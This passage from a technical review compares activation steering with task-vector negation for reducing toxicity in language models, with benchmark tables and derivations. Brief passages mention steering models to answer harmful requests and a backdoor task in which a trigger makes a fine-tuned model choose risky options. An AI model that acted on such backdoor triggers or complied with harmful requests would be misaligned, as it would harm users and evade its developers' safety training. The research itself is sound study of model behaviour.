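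| DAPI | 0.089 | 18.78 |

DAPI reduced toxicity by 78.5 percent, and by about the same share on the larger GPT-2 XL. Perplexity barely changed, but it was measured on Wikipedia articles, which are rarely toxic, so the method probably subtracts nothing from most of them. In several variants, including one with steering at layer 1, perplexity matched the unsteered model's to four decimal places. The test therefore shows that DAPI has little effect on encyclopedia text, but it is weak evidence about the quality of text that DAPI does steer. Human ratings are better evidence of that quality. Four language-processing experts compared continuations of 100 prompts and rated DAPI's as less toxic than the original model's and equally natural.

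Separate vectors helped most with types of toxicity that were rare in the training data, which contained only 478 threats and 1,405 identity attacks but about 8,000 examples each of insults and obscenity. On prompts classed as identity hate, a single vector cut toxicity by 32 percent and separate vectors cut it by 70 percent. On obscene prompts, the reductions were 48 and 53 percent. Varying the steering strength also helped. A fixed coefficient of 17 left toxicity at 0.140, while variable coefficients averaging 16.8 left it at 0.089, so the gain came from where the method steered more strongly, not from stronger steering overall.

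*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) finds a similar advantage on newer models. Its method represents both toxic and neutral text with several cluster centers each, instead of a single mean. It lowered toxicity by up to 43 percent compared with Linear-AcT, which learns a single map from toxic to neutral activations. The gains were largest on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B.

Partial projection gives a smaller reduction. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, average toxicity fell from 50.4 to 31.4 percent on Mistral-7B and from 50.9 to 36.2 percent on GPT-J-6B. Perplexity rose by 19 percent on Mistral-7B and by 36 percent on a fine-tuned version of it, although the researchers write in their conclusion that it did not increase. On GPT-2 Medium, toxicity barely changed. The researchers suggest that small models can't represent toxicity well enough for this kind of control. That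 seems unlikely to be the whole reason, since DAPI works on GPT-2 Large and another editing method in the same experiment more than halved toxicity on GPT-2 Medium. The chosen directions may suit that model badly.

### When low toxicity means broken text

Goyal and colleagues expressed the strength of their autoencoder steering as a multiple of the largest value that a feature reached in the autoencoder's training data. A strength of 1 therefore subtracts the toxic feature's maximum, and a higher strength would push even that maximum below zero.

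Subtracting one layer 5 feature in GPT-2 Small brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and 2.5. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the fluency of 250 sampled texts, it rated nearly all the output as incoherent from a strength of 1.5 upward. Gradient ascent had the same problem on GPT-2 Large. Setting the toxic feature to zero, which removes only as much of the feature as is present, had a much milder effect and lowered toxicity by about 0.14.

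Steering worked far better on Gemma-2-2B, where toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5 and constant steering left fluency roughly unchanged. Gemma is larger and its autoencoder has a different design, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the improvement.

At a strength of 2.5, GPT-2 Small could no longer write, but it kept most of its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks that only require choosing an answer. The largest drop was about 6 percent, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Goyal and colleagues infer that the model's knowledge survived and that it only had trouble finding replacement words. The knowledge may have survived, but a model this small has little accuracy to lose on many of these benchmarks.

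They also asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B about the history of swear words and the harm that slurs do. With per-token steering at strengths of 1 and 2, its answers resembled those of the unsteered model, except that some of the offensive words were censored or garbled. This is a good result for detoxification, because a model is more useful if it can discuss slurs sensibly.

Reversing the sign of a steering vector helps show whether it controls toxicity or just damages the model. If subtracting a toxic direction lowers toxicity, adding it should raise toxicity. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied this check to models that generate protein sequences, where "toxic" has its biological meaning. Adding and subtracting the vector both lowered predicted toxicity and made the sequences worse, so the vector was mainly disrupting the model.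 As another check, *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares each steering vector with ten random vectors at the same coefficient. Steering toward certain concepts can also produce the opposite behavior, according to earlier research cited in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025).

### Damage to summaries and general ability

A summary can be fluent and still misreport its source, so summarization can reveal damage from steering that short continuations can hide. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered topic, sentiment, readability or toxicity while thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, summarized conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

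When Braun and colleagues steered sentiment in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, its summaries matched human reference summaries about equally well for coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5. Beyond about 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in all the models. The models first began to invent facts that fit the intended tone. For example, subtracting the vector for positive sentiment made them add bad news that the source did not contain. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models could be steered more strongly before this happened.

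These experiments provide limited evidence about detoxification. Ordinary summaries of these texts are rarely toxic, so there was almost no toxicity for subtracting the vector to reduce. The steep loss of quality that Braun and colleagues report for toxicity came from adding the vector, which works against the models' safety training.

Prompting the model for the desired tone or style had almost no effect on quality, and in larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering did. Prompting is therefore the baseline that steering has to beat in a capable model. Combining prompting with steering gave the strongest control at moderate coefficients.

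For traits such as sycophancy, researchers often use persona vectors, which are mean-difference vectors built automatically from a description of the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes subtracting them to suppress a trait that fine-tuning accidentally introduced. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, found that subtraction suppresses the trait but that MMLU accuracy tends to fall as the coefficient grows. The damage to longer answers is probably greater than the drop in MMLU suggests.

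### Unintended changes in other behaviors

Siu and colleagues tested whether steering one behavior changes others. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods, aiming to make the models answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then tested the models on 17 datasets that also cover social behavior, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment. They did not steer against toxicity itself, though one of the bias tests measures whether models agree with ToxiGen statements.

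Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the score changes on datasets outside the steered category:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\big)^2}$$

If three scores change by 0, 3 and −12 points, $E$ is about 7.1. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, so improvements also count as side effects.

Reasoning scores barely changed, with average entanglement below 2 percent. Social behavior and moral and political judgment changed most, by more than 10 percent on Llama-3.1-8B in the worst category and around 5 percent on the other two models. Making models answer harmful requests also tended to make them more sycophantic. Reducing hallucination shifted Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Testing only reasoning or general knowledge would have missed most of these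 changes.

The default setup tests how much each direction changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions and discards the most disruptive ones. Without this screening, entanglement more than doubled in many cases. Screening reduces effectiveness somewhat, but it needs only a set of unrelated prompts and could be used with any steering vector.

The comparison between offset and projection is less clear. For bias, a method that projects out a mean-difference direction achieved 5.2 to 6.8 units of improvement per unit of entanglement, compared with slightly below zero to 4.1 for a method that adds a constant vector. But the methods also built their vectors from differently formatted prompts and applied them at different layers and tokens, so the advantage may not come from projection.

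### Steering only where it is needed

Conditional methods run a detector before subtracting the steering direction. CAST, an early example, steers only when the activation is similar enough to a chosen direction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead vary the steering strength continuously. Their method, DSAS, can be combined with almost any steering method.

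DSAS needs three sets of text: examples of the unwanted behavior, examples of the desired behavior, and neutral examples that steering should leave alone. The toxicity experiments used only 32 sentences in each. At every steered layer, a small classifier learns to distinguish unwanted from neutral activations. Its output $g(h)$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far to move from the original activation toward the steered one. For a constant offset with coefficient $\lambda$, the result is

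$$h' = h - \lambda\,g(h)\,s$$

where $s$ is the toxic steering vector. With $\lambda = 2$, a token that the classifier scores at 0.9 receives $-1.8s$, and one scored at 0.05 receives only $-0.1s$.

The researchers tested three models on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. For each method, they report the strength with the lowest toxicity among those that kept Wikipedia perplexity within 5 percent and MMLU within 3 percent of the original:

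| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Mean-difference vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Mean-difference vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

LinEAS, the strongest unconditional method on the smallest model, learns to rescale and shift each number in the activation. DSAS lowered toxicity in every pairing, and MMLU fell by about one point with or without it. The researchers appear to have picked the strengths using toxicity on the test prompts, which makes every row look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. The gap between rows with and without DSAS is more trustworthy, and it also appears across the full range of strengths.

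One demonstration steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity, and toward refusals. Given the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, the model with an unconditional mean-difference vector continued with programming. With DSAS, which uses a detector to protect harmless text, the model continued the story, even at twice the strength. When the prompt did mention bananas, DSAS suppressed them, but the steered text could still be nonsense. In one continuation, a monkey lived in a numbered text file.

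*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also limits the subtraction to certain numbers within each activation. A first gate permanently excludes numbers that don't distinguish toxic from non-toxic examples. At each step, a second gate allows a remaining number to be changed only if its current value is more typical of toxic text. If a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with equal spread, the second gate allows a change only when the value is above 1.

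Without steering, 6.52 percent of Gemma-3 4B's continuations were toxic. Within a fixed limit on lost ability, DSAS reduced this to 3.52 percent, and adding these gates reduced it to 0.48 percent. CAST reduced it to 3.70 percent alone and 2.14 percent with the gates. Fereidouni and colleagues credit the second gate with most of the gain. That holds for Qwen-3, but with CAST on Gemma-3, the first gate alone did slightly better than the second alone, with a rate of 2.78 percent compared with 3.06 percent.

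Detecting toxicity first also improves projection. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* projected only where a classifier predicted toxicity. Toxicity on Mistral-7B fell to 28.6 percent with a perplexity of 8.6, compared with 31.4 percent and 9.2 for constant projection at the last layer. Selective steering can reduce toxicity further because it can be stronger where it is applied.

### When the detector is wrong

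A conditional method steers harmless text when its detector gives a false alarm. Suppose one token in twenty needs steering, and the detector flags 90 percent of those tokens and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. The method then steers 14 percent of all tokens, and about two thirds of these are harmless. This is still much less interference than steering every token.

Cho and colleagues measured the harm of unnecessary steering by subtracting the closest toxicity vector even when its similarity to the text was negative. Compared with leaving such text alone, this raised perplexity from 18.8 to 21.9 and toxicity from 0.089 to 0.145.

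Occasionally steering at the wrong moment may matter less. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) steers speech models so they respond better when a user interrupts. The researchers deliberately triggered the steering at random wrong moments, and answer quality declined gradually as these errors became more frequent. Toxicity vectors could behave differently, but the same test would be easy to run on them.

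False alarms are harder to avoid when unwanted and ordinary prompts look alike. Siu and colleagues set their conditional threshold using everyday instructions. For harmful requests, conditional steering was as effective as unscreened steering and had far fewer side effects. It did poorly on bias, however, and they suspect that the detector reacted too often because the bias questions resembled everyday instructions.

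Steering can also miss text that needs it. On GPT-2 Small, Goyal and colleagues found that toxicity was 0.05 to 0.12 higher when they steered only the tokens that activated a toxic feature than when they steered the whole text once any token had activated one. The words leading up to an insult are often harmless individually, so steering that starts only at a toxic token may come too late. Braun and colleagues found that skipping tokens that already matched the desired behavior protected summary quality but weakened control.

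If the classifier in DSAS learns nothing useful, it outputs about 0.5 for every token. DSAS then becomes ordinary steering at half strength, which a larger coefficient can correct. A confidently wrong classifier is a more serious problem. If it had learned to associate the names of minorities with toxicity, it would steer the sentences that mention them. DSAS also trains its classifiers on averages over whole sentences but applies them to single tokens, which may make individual decisions less reliable.

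Eshraghi and colleagues try to reduce such errors by giving the detector a memory. A detector that sees only the current token can't tell a brief dip in an otherwise acceptable sentence from the start of a long drift. Their controller, CLABS, measures how far each token falls short of a target along the steering direction, which gives an error $e_t$. It also keeps a running average and uses both to set the probability of steering:

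$$\bar e_t = (1-\gamma)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \gamma e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_1 e_t + \kappa_2 \bar e_t$$

The controller limits the result to between 0 and 1. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set how strongly it reacts to the current token and to the recent past. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a running average that starts at zero, a single error of 2 raises the average to 0.2, while ten in a row raise it to about 1.3. A sustained drift therefore leads to much more steering than one unusual token.

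A method can seem less disruptive just because it steers fewer tokens, so Eshraghi and colleagues compare methods that steer the same share of tokens. On two models and three target behaviors, including lower toxicity, CLABS and a simpler version without memory changed behavior the most and preserved fluency best. Memory helped most when the method could steer only a small share of tokens. Memory can't correct a poor steering direction, though, because the controller measures its error along the same direction it uses to steer.

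## When the two subtractions are equivalent and when they differ

In an online discussion of activation addition, a reader pointed out that Ilharco and colleagues had already reduced toxic text by subtracting vectors. One of the researchers behind activation addition replied that the two techniques were not obviously comparable, because task vector negation subtracts weights rather than activations, and guessed that they were not very similar.

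Subtracting a fixed steering vector or projecting a direction out at every layer has exactly the same effect as changing certain parameters of the model. But most weight changes, including nearly all task vectors, shift the activations by an amount that depends on the input, which no fixed steering vector can reproduce.

### A fixed offset is a change of bias

A linear layer multiplies its input $z$ by a weight matrix $W$ and may then add a fixed vector $b$, the bias. Subtracting a steering vector from the output gives

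$$(Wz + b) - \alpha s = Wz + (b - \alpha s)$$

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Why Steering Works* to treat steering as a special case of parameter editing. Subtracting $\alpha s$ from the bias of the last matrix in a layer's MLP has exactly the same effect, for every text, as subtracting it from the residual stream after that layer.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, state the opposite, that weights cannot absorb a constant offset. The two claims are compatible because Glass and colleagues mean only the weight matrices, not the biases. A matrix maps the zero vector to zero, so no change to $W$ alone can add the same vector for every input. Many current models, including the Llama family, have no biases on the matrices that write to the residual stream, so a permanent offset there requires adding a bias to the architecture.

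The one exception is the input to the first layer. Each token's first vector comes from a row of the embedding table, so subtracting $\alpha s$ from every row steers this input without a bias. This rarely helps, because researchers usually steer at much later layers.

The equivalence also requires steering to add the same offset at every token. A bias change therefore cannot reproduce conditional methods such as CAST and DSAS, which set the strength token by token. It also cannot reproduce methods that steer only the answer, because a bias acts on the user's prompt too.

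Ostermann and colleagues class steering as a separate form of adaptation because it leaves the parameters unchanged. When steering adds the same vector at every token, storing that vector in the parameters instead gives identical outputs, so their disagreement with Xu and colleagues is about where to store it. But the equivalent parameter change affects only 4,096 numbers at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas a task vector usually changes many large matrices throughout the model.

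### A projection folds into the output matrices

Let $d$ be a direction of length one and $x$ the residual stream before a module adds its output $Wt$, where $t$ is the input to the module's last matrix. Projecting $d$ out of the sum gives

$$(I - dd^{\top})(x + Wt) = (I - dd^{\top})x + (W - dd^{\top}W)\,t$$

If earlier projections have already removed $d$ from $x$, the first term is simply $x$. The projection then has the same effect as replacing $W$ with $W - dd^{\top}W$, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) proves. With $d = (1, 0)$, for example,

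$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

For $t = (1, 1)$, the original matrix adds $(3, 3)$ to the stream and the edited matrix adds $(0, 3)$, the same vector that projection would leave.

The proof holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream. Glass and colleagues list the embedding table, the attention output matrices and the MLP output matrices. Editing these matrices generally can't reproduce projection at a single layer exactly, because the incoming $x$ still contains $d$. Later layers can also write $d$ back into the stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) cites this as its reason for projecting a direction found at layer 40 out of the stream at all 80 layers. In two runs on 50 test items each, this cut the number of answers with the targeted behavior from 21 to 9 and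 from 23 to 5. Projecting out a random direction changed the wording of most answers but left the behavior in place.

The weight edit and the activation edit match exactly only when they remove the component along $d$ completely. To weaken a behavior without erasing it, Glass and colleagues subtract a fraction $a$ of the projection, which gives $W - a\,dd^{\top}W$. Suppose two modules each add 4 along $d$ and $a$ is 0.5. The edited matrices add 2 each, for a total of 4. Halving the stream's component along $d$ after each module during generation leaves 2 after the first module and $(2 + 4)/2 = 3$ after the second.

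The affine version of projection, which moves the component along $d$ to a harmless average $c$, folds in too. One projects $d$ out of every matrix and then adds $c\,d$ to each row of the embedding table. No later module can write along $d$ any more, so the component stays at $c$. (In models that reuse the embedding table to compute their predictions, this edit would also change the predictions directly.)

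### Why a task vector rarely acts like a fixed offset

The simplest task vector for a matrix has rank one, so it is the product of a column $b$ and a row $a^{\top}$. Subtracting it gives

$$(W - \lambda\, b a^{\top})\,z = Wz - \lambda\,(a^{\top}z)\,b$$

The edit always moves the output along $b$, but the input decides how far and which way. With $a = (1, -1)$ and $\lambda = 1$:

| Input $z$ | $a^{\top}z$ | Shift from the weight change | Shift from a fixed offset |
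|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | $-2b$ | $-b$ |
| (2, 1) | 1 | $-b$ | $-b$ |
| (2, 2) | 0 | none | $-b$ |
| (1, 3) | −2 | $+2b$ | $-b$ |

In the last row, subtracting the task vector *adds* $b$. If $b$ stands for the unwanted behavior, the edit pushes that input toward the behavior. A fixed offset never does this, but it also shifts the third input, which the task vector leaves unchanged. An update of rank 32 sums 32 such terms, so the shift can vary in direction as well as size.

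Projection is the special case where $b = d$ and $a = W^{\top}d$. It measures the same component that it removes, so it always moves that component toward zero. In a task vector, training sets $a$ and $b$ separately, so $a$ need not equal $W^{\top}b$.

A task vector still comes close to a fixed offset if $a^{\top}z$ is about the same for every input. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found fine-tuning runs that come close to this. They trained LoRA updates on Gemma 3 12B for tasks that reward acting on a general idea without stating it. In one task, the model learns to pick the riskier of two options and is then tested on whether it describes itself as risk-seeking.

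A rank-64 update to a single MLP matrix could have added vectors in many directions. The researchers recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so they lay along one line. Absolute values hide sign changes, such as the one in the last row of the table, so this result alone doesn't show that the shift is constant.

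Replacing the update with a fixed vector is a better test. On a task about an unnamed numerical function, the average of the added vectors worked at early layers, but it was less consistent than the LoRA update and generalized less well. Steering vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed LoRA on all the tasks except those with a backdoor, where both methods generalized poorly.

Even here, the usual method for computing a steering vector would have produced a different vector. For tasks that gave a function or city a codename, the researchers also subtracted the activation for the codename from the activation for the real concept. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to this difference. Vectors trained with different random seeds also had low similarity to one another, so quite different vectors can produce much the same behavior.

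A fixed shift at one layer can also have effects in later layers that depend on the input. In the backdoor task, the model should choose the risky option only if a trigger appears in the prompt. Always adding the same vector at the last token was enough to produce this behavior on examples like those in training. Wang and colleagues have preliminary evidence that this works through attention, which brings information from the trigger, when there is one, to the shifted last token.

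*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports a contrasting result. A rank-one LoRA on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct recovered 73 to 90 percent of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning, but steering with the LoRA's own directions gave inconclusive results. Noticeable effects required more than 50 times the normal activation magnitude, and at that strength the model tended to keep backtracking with words like "Wait". Since a rank-one update always writes along the same direction in a given matrix, the steering probably lacked the timing provided by $a^{\top}z$, which turns the shift up and down. If so, one vector should capture a constant disposition such as rudeness more easily than a skill with many steps, though two studies on different models are weak evidence for this.

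### Matching fine-tuning inside an MLP

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask how closely steering can imitate fine-tuning when both changes are small. A simple MLP computes $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1 h)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Write $m = \phi(W_1h)$ for the hidden features and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\phi$ at that point. To first order, shifting the input by $\Delta h$ and fine-tuning the two matrices change the output by

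$$\Delta y_{\text{steer}} \approx W_2 D\,W_1\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta y_{\text{ft}} \approx W_2 D\,\Delta W_1\,h + \Delta W_2\,m$$

The steering term matches the first fine-tuning term whenever $W_1\Delta h = \Delta W_1 h$. Steering has no term corresponding to $\Delta W_2\,m$, which comes from the change to the output matrix. The same holds for the gated MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which have two input matrices instead of one.

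A small MLP shows how steering with a fixed vector can fail to reproduce a weight change. Let the input $h$ be a single number and the output be $(m, 0)$, where $m = \phi(h)$ and $\phi$ is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For $h = 2$, the output is $(2, 0)$. If fine-tuning changes the output matrix so that the MLP computes $(m, 0.2m)$, the output becomes $(2, 0.4)$. Steering before the original MLP can't produce this output, because changing $h$ only moves the output along the first axis. Adding $(0, 0.4)$ after the MLP does produce it, but $h = 3$ needs a shift of $(0, 0.6)$, so no fixed vector works for both inputs.

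In full-sized MLPs, which have far more hidden features, a shift computed separately for each token could often produce the missing change from the input side as well. But that shift might have to be large, and the approximation holds only for small shifts because the terms it neglects grow roughly with the square of the change. The perplexity results for GPT-2 Large showed that negation already goes beyond this range in practice.

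Adila and colleagues conclude that steering should come later than the MLP's input. Even steering the MLP's output isn't enough, because that output accounts for only 40 to 70 percent of the size of the layer's output. The rest comes from attention and the residual stream carried over from earlier layers. They therefore steer at every layer, after these contributions have been added together.

### Functions that only one method can express

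They also prove that each method can do things the other can't. In a module that turns $x$ into $x + W_2F(x)$, with the features $F$ held fixed, fine-tuning $W_2$ can reweight the features but leaves $x$ unchanged. Their form of steering multiplies the whole sum by a matrix, so it applies the same transformation to $x$ and the module's contribution.

In one dimension, with ReLU for $F$ and $W_2 = 1$, the module has slope 1 for negative inputs and slope 2 for positive ones. Fine-tuning can set the second slope to any value but leaves the first at 1. Steering can scale both slopes, but the second stays twice the first.

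| Goal | Slopes needed | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only what the module adds | 1 and 1 | Yes | No |
| Remove everything | 0 and 0 | No | Yes |
| Compute the absolute value of $x$ | −1 and 1 | No | No |

Using both reaches the third goal by setting $W_2$ to −2 and multiplying the sum by −1. The published proof inverts the wrong matrix at one step, but the result still holds after correcting this.

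The first two rows matter most for removing a behavior. If a module writes the behavior into the stream, changing its weights can cancel the behavior there without altering the incoming information. If the behavior arrives from earlier layers, changing this module's output weights can't generally remove it, whereas steering can. However, the proof covers only a single module with fixed features. Fine-tuning also changes the features and the earlier layers, so it has more ways to change the behavior than the proof covers.

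In this proof, "steering" means a learned matrix, which is far more flexible than a steering vector. Subtracting a fixed vector would shift the whole function up or down without changing either slope, so it couldn't achieve any of the three goals.

The same distinction limits what follows from their experiments. Their steering module computes a new shift for each activation. Trained on each task, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average while training 0.04 percent as many parameters. When they trained one fixed vector per layer instead, the average gap to full fine-tuning widened:

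| Model | Input-dependent module | Fixed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Even these fixed vectors had advantages over ordinary negative steering. They acted at every layer, and gradient descent had tuned them for the task, whereas a mean-difference vector isn't tuned this way. In all these experiments, the model was also trained to do something better, and nothing was subtracted, so near parity with fine-tuning is not evidence that negative steering can replace task vector negation.

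If the shift may depend on the input without any restriction, steering can copy any fine-tuned model. One runs both models on the same text and adds the difference between their activations, $h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{pre}}$. Adila and colleagues use this only as a theoretical target, but subtracting it instead gives a known detoxification method. Let $U$ be the matrix that converts the final activation into token scores, and suppose that fine-tuning left it unchanged. Then

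$$U\big(h_{\text{pre}} - \beta\,(h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{pre}})\big) = (1+\beta)\,Uh_{\text{pre}} - \beta\,Uh_{\text{ft}}$$

This is the DExperts formula, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. DExperts is therefore negative steering at the last layer, with a vector recomputed at every token. It requires running two models instead of one, but it outperformed weight negation on Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B.

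### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Perin and colleagues convert a steering vector $s$ into a weight change that pushes the output along $s$. They call this change a training-free task vector, although it isn't the difference between two trained models. In their main experiments, they apply it to the attention output matrices of several neighboring layers.

One way to do this would be to make the average input $\mu$ produce the shift $s$. The smallest weight change with that effect is $s\mu^{\top}/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Perin and colleagues instead use the singular value decomposition of the matrix they are editing. With $\bar s = s/\lVert s\rVert$,

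$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad q = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu^{\top}v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i, \qquad \Delta W = \bar s\,q^{\top}$$

The matrix responds to the input directions $v_i$ with strengths $\sigma_i$. The vector $q$ corresponds to $a$ in the rank-one example above, so $q^{\top}z$ determines how far each input moves the output. Suppressing a trait means replacing $W$ with $W - \alpha\,\Delta W$.

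Suppose that $W$ responds to the first input axis with strength 3 and to the second with strength 1, and that $\mu = (2, -1)$ and $\bar s = (0, 1)$. Then

$$q = (3, -1), \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W\mu = (0, 7) = 7\,\bar s$$

Perin and colleagues prove three properties of the construction:

- $\Delta W$ has the same Frobenius norm as $W$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the example, both norms are $\sqrt{10}$. The coefficient therefore has a direct meaning. To suppress the trait "evil" in Llama-3.1-8B they use 0.04, so each edit is 4 percent as large as the matrix it changes.
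- Applied to the average input, $\Delta W$ gives $c\,\bar s$ with $c = \sum_i \sigma_i\,|\mu^{\top}v_i|$, which is never negative. On average, adding the edit moves the output along the steering direction, and subtracting it moves the output the other way.
- For a fixed $\mu$, the edit is linear in the steering vector. Subtracting the edit for a trait is the same as adding the edit for the reversed steering vector, and combining edits is the same as combining vectors. In practice, the researchers estimate a separate $\mu$ for each trait, so edits for several traits combine only approximately.

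These properties concern matrices, and whether a trait declines has to be tested by experiment. The second property also holds only on average. In the example, the input $(-1, 2)$ gives $q^{\top}z = -5$, so subtracting the edit pushes this input toward the trait. The sign function may make such reversals more common because it gives a direction full weight even when the average input has only a small component along it. Individual inputs will often have the opposite sign along such a direction.

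The edit is therefore not equivalent to the steering vector it came from. It gave a better trade-off between trait score and MMLU than steering did at the same layer, across a range of coefficients. Perin and colleagues attribute this to encoding the intervention in the weights. That can't be the whole reason, because a bias change is also stored in the parameters and has exactly the same effect as adding a fixed offset. A more likely cause is that the edit shifts activations by an amount that varies with the input.

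### The activation traces of fine-tuning

One can also measure how a weight change shifts the activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to learn something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes or a habit of giving risky financial advice. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations between each fine-tuned model and its original over 10,000 unrelated web texts.

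These averages revealed the subject of the training data. When the researchers added a multiple of one of these averages to the model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests. A GPT-5 agent that saw such results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

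Fine-tuning on narrow data thus shifts the activations by a constant part and a remainder that depends on the text and averages to zero:

$$h_{\text{ft}}(x) - h_{\text{pre}}(x) = \bar\delta + r(x)$$

A fixed steering vector can add or cancel $\bar\delta$ but not $r(x)$. To see what the constant part contributes, Minder and colleagues reset the fine-tuned model's component along $\bar\delta$ to its value in the original model. With $P$ as the projection onto $\bar\delta$,

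$$\tilde h = P h_{\text{pre}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{ft}}$$

The models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, so the constant shift had been helping them predict it. On ordinary web text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, which fits the researchers' view that the shift is a form of overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but about as much as it did when the researchers reset unrelated directions.

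A copy fine-tuned only on toxic comments may well carry such a trace, because all its training examples share a subject and a tone. Minder and colleagues did not test such a copy. If the trace is there, negating the task vector subtracts roughly $\lambda\bar\delta$ from the activations on every text, including harmless text, so negation behaves partly like unconditional steering.

The trace depends on how narrow the fine-tuning data is. Adding one unrelated web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened it considerably, though some models then learned the intended facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the toxic comments might therefore produce a task vector that interferes less with harmless text, but it might also make the fine-tuned copy less toxic.

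### Directions that move as the weights change

A task vector is the sum of many training steps, and each step starts from slightly different weights. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, study whether the useful directions stay put along the way. They link the two spaces with a first-order formula. If $J(x)$ is the derivative of an activation with respect to the weights, a small weight change $\delta$ shifts the activation by

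$$h(x;\,\theta+\delta) - h(x;\,\theta) \approx J(x)\,\delta$$

Averaging this shift over examples gives a candidate steering vector. The researchers took one gradient step on true and false statements with Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared the resulting shift with a mean-difference vector from 80 labeled pairs. The cosine similarity peaked at 0.58 in layers 19 and 20. Two random vectors in the model's 896-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so these two are clearly related, though still about 55 degrees apart. Adding the gradient-based vector to the unmodified model's activations improved accuracy by up to 10 points, much as the mean-difference vector did.

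With a learning rate ten times as high, the alignment collapsed after the same single step. The link was also weaker for random weight changes selected because they improved a task. Steering vectors derived from these changes beat random directions in 9 of 14 combinations of model and task. One such vector raised OLMo-7B's score on yes-or-no questions by 1.2 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 17 points.

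The gradient directions drift over longer training. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained a small transformer on four digit-sequence tasks, overtrained it on one until it forgot another, and then retrained it on the mixture for 100 steps. During retraining, the subspace that held most of a task's gradients shifted, and its overlap with its starting position fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. When they confined the retraining to the starting subspace, the model solved only 10 percent of the forgotten task's problems, compared with 30 percent without the restriction. In LoRA experiments on two small GPT-2 models, the starting subspace contained about 15 percent of the total weight change, while the first ten steps together spanned about 77 percent of it.

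A steering vector may therefore resemble the first step of a toxic fine-tuning run much more than it resembles the finished task vector. This is an extrapolation, because the drift was measured in the gradients of very small models, not in steering vectors. Directions in activation space could be more stable than gradients. Minder and colleagues cite earlier work in which some behavioral directions stayed the same between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. One can test this for a particular behavior by recomputing the steering vector after fine-tuning and measuring its cosine similarity to the original.

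## Experiments that test both methods on the same model

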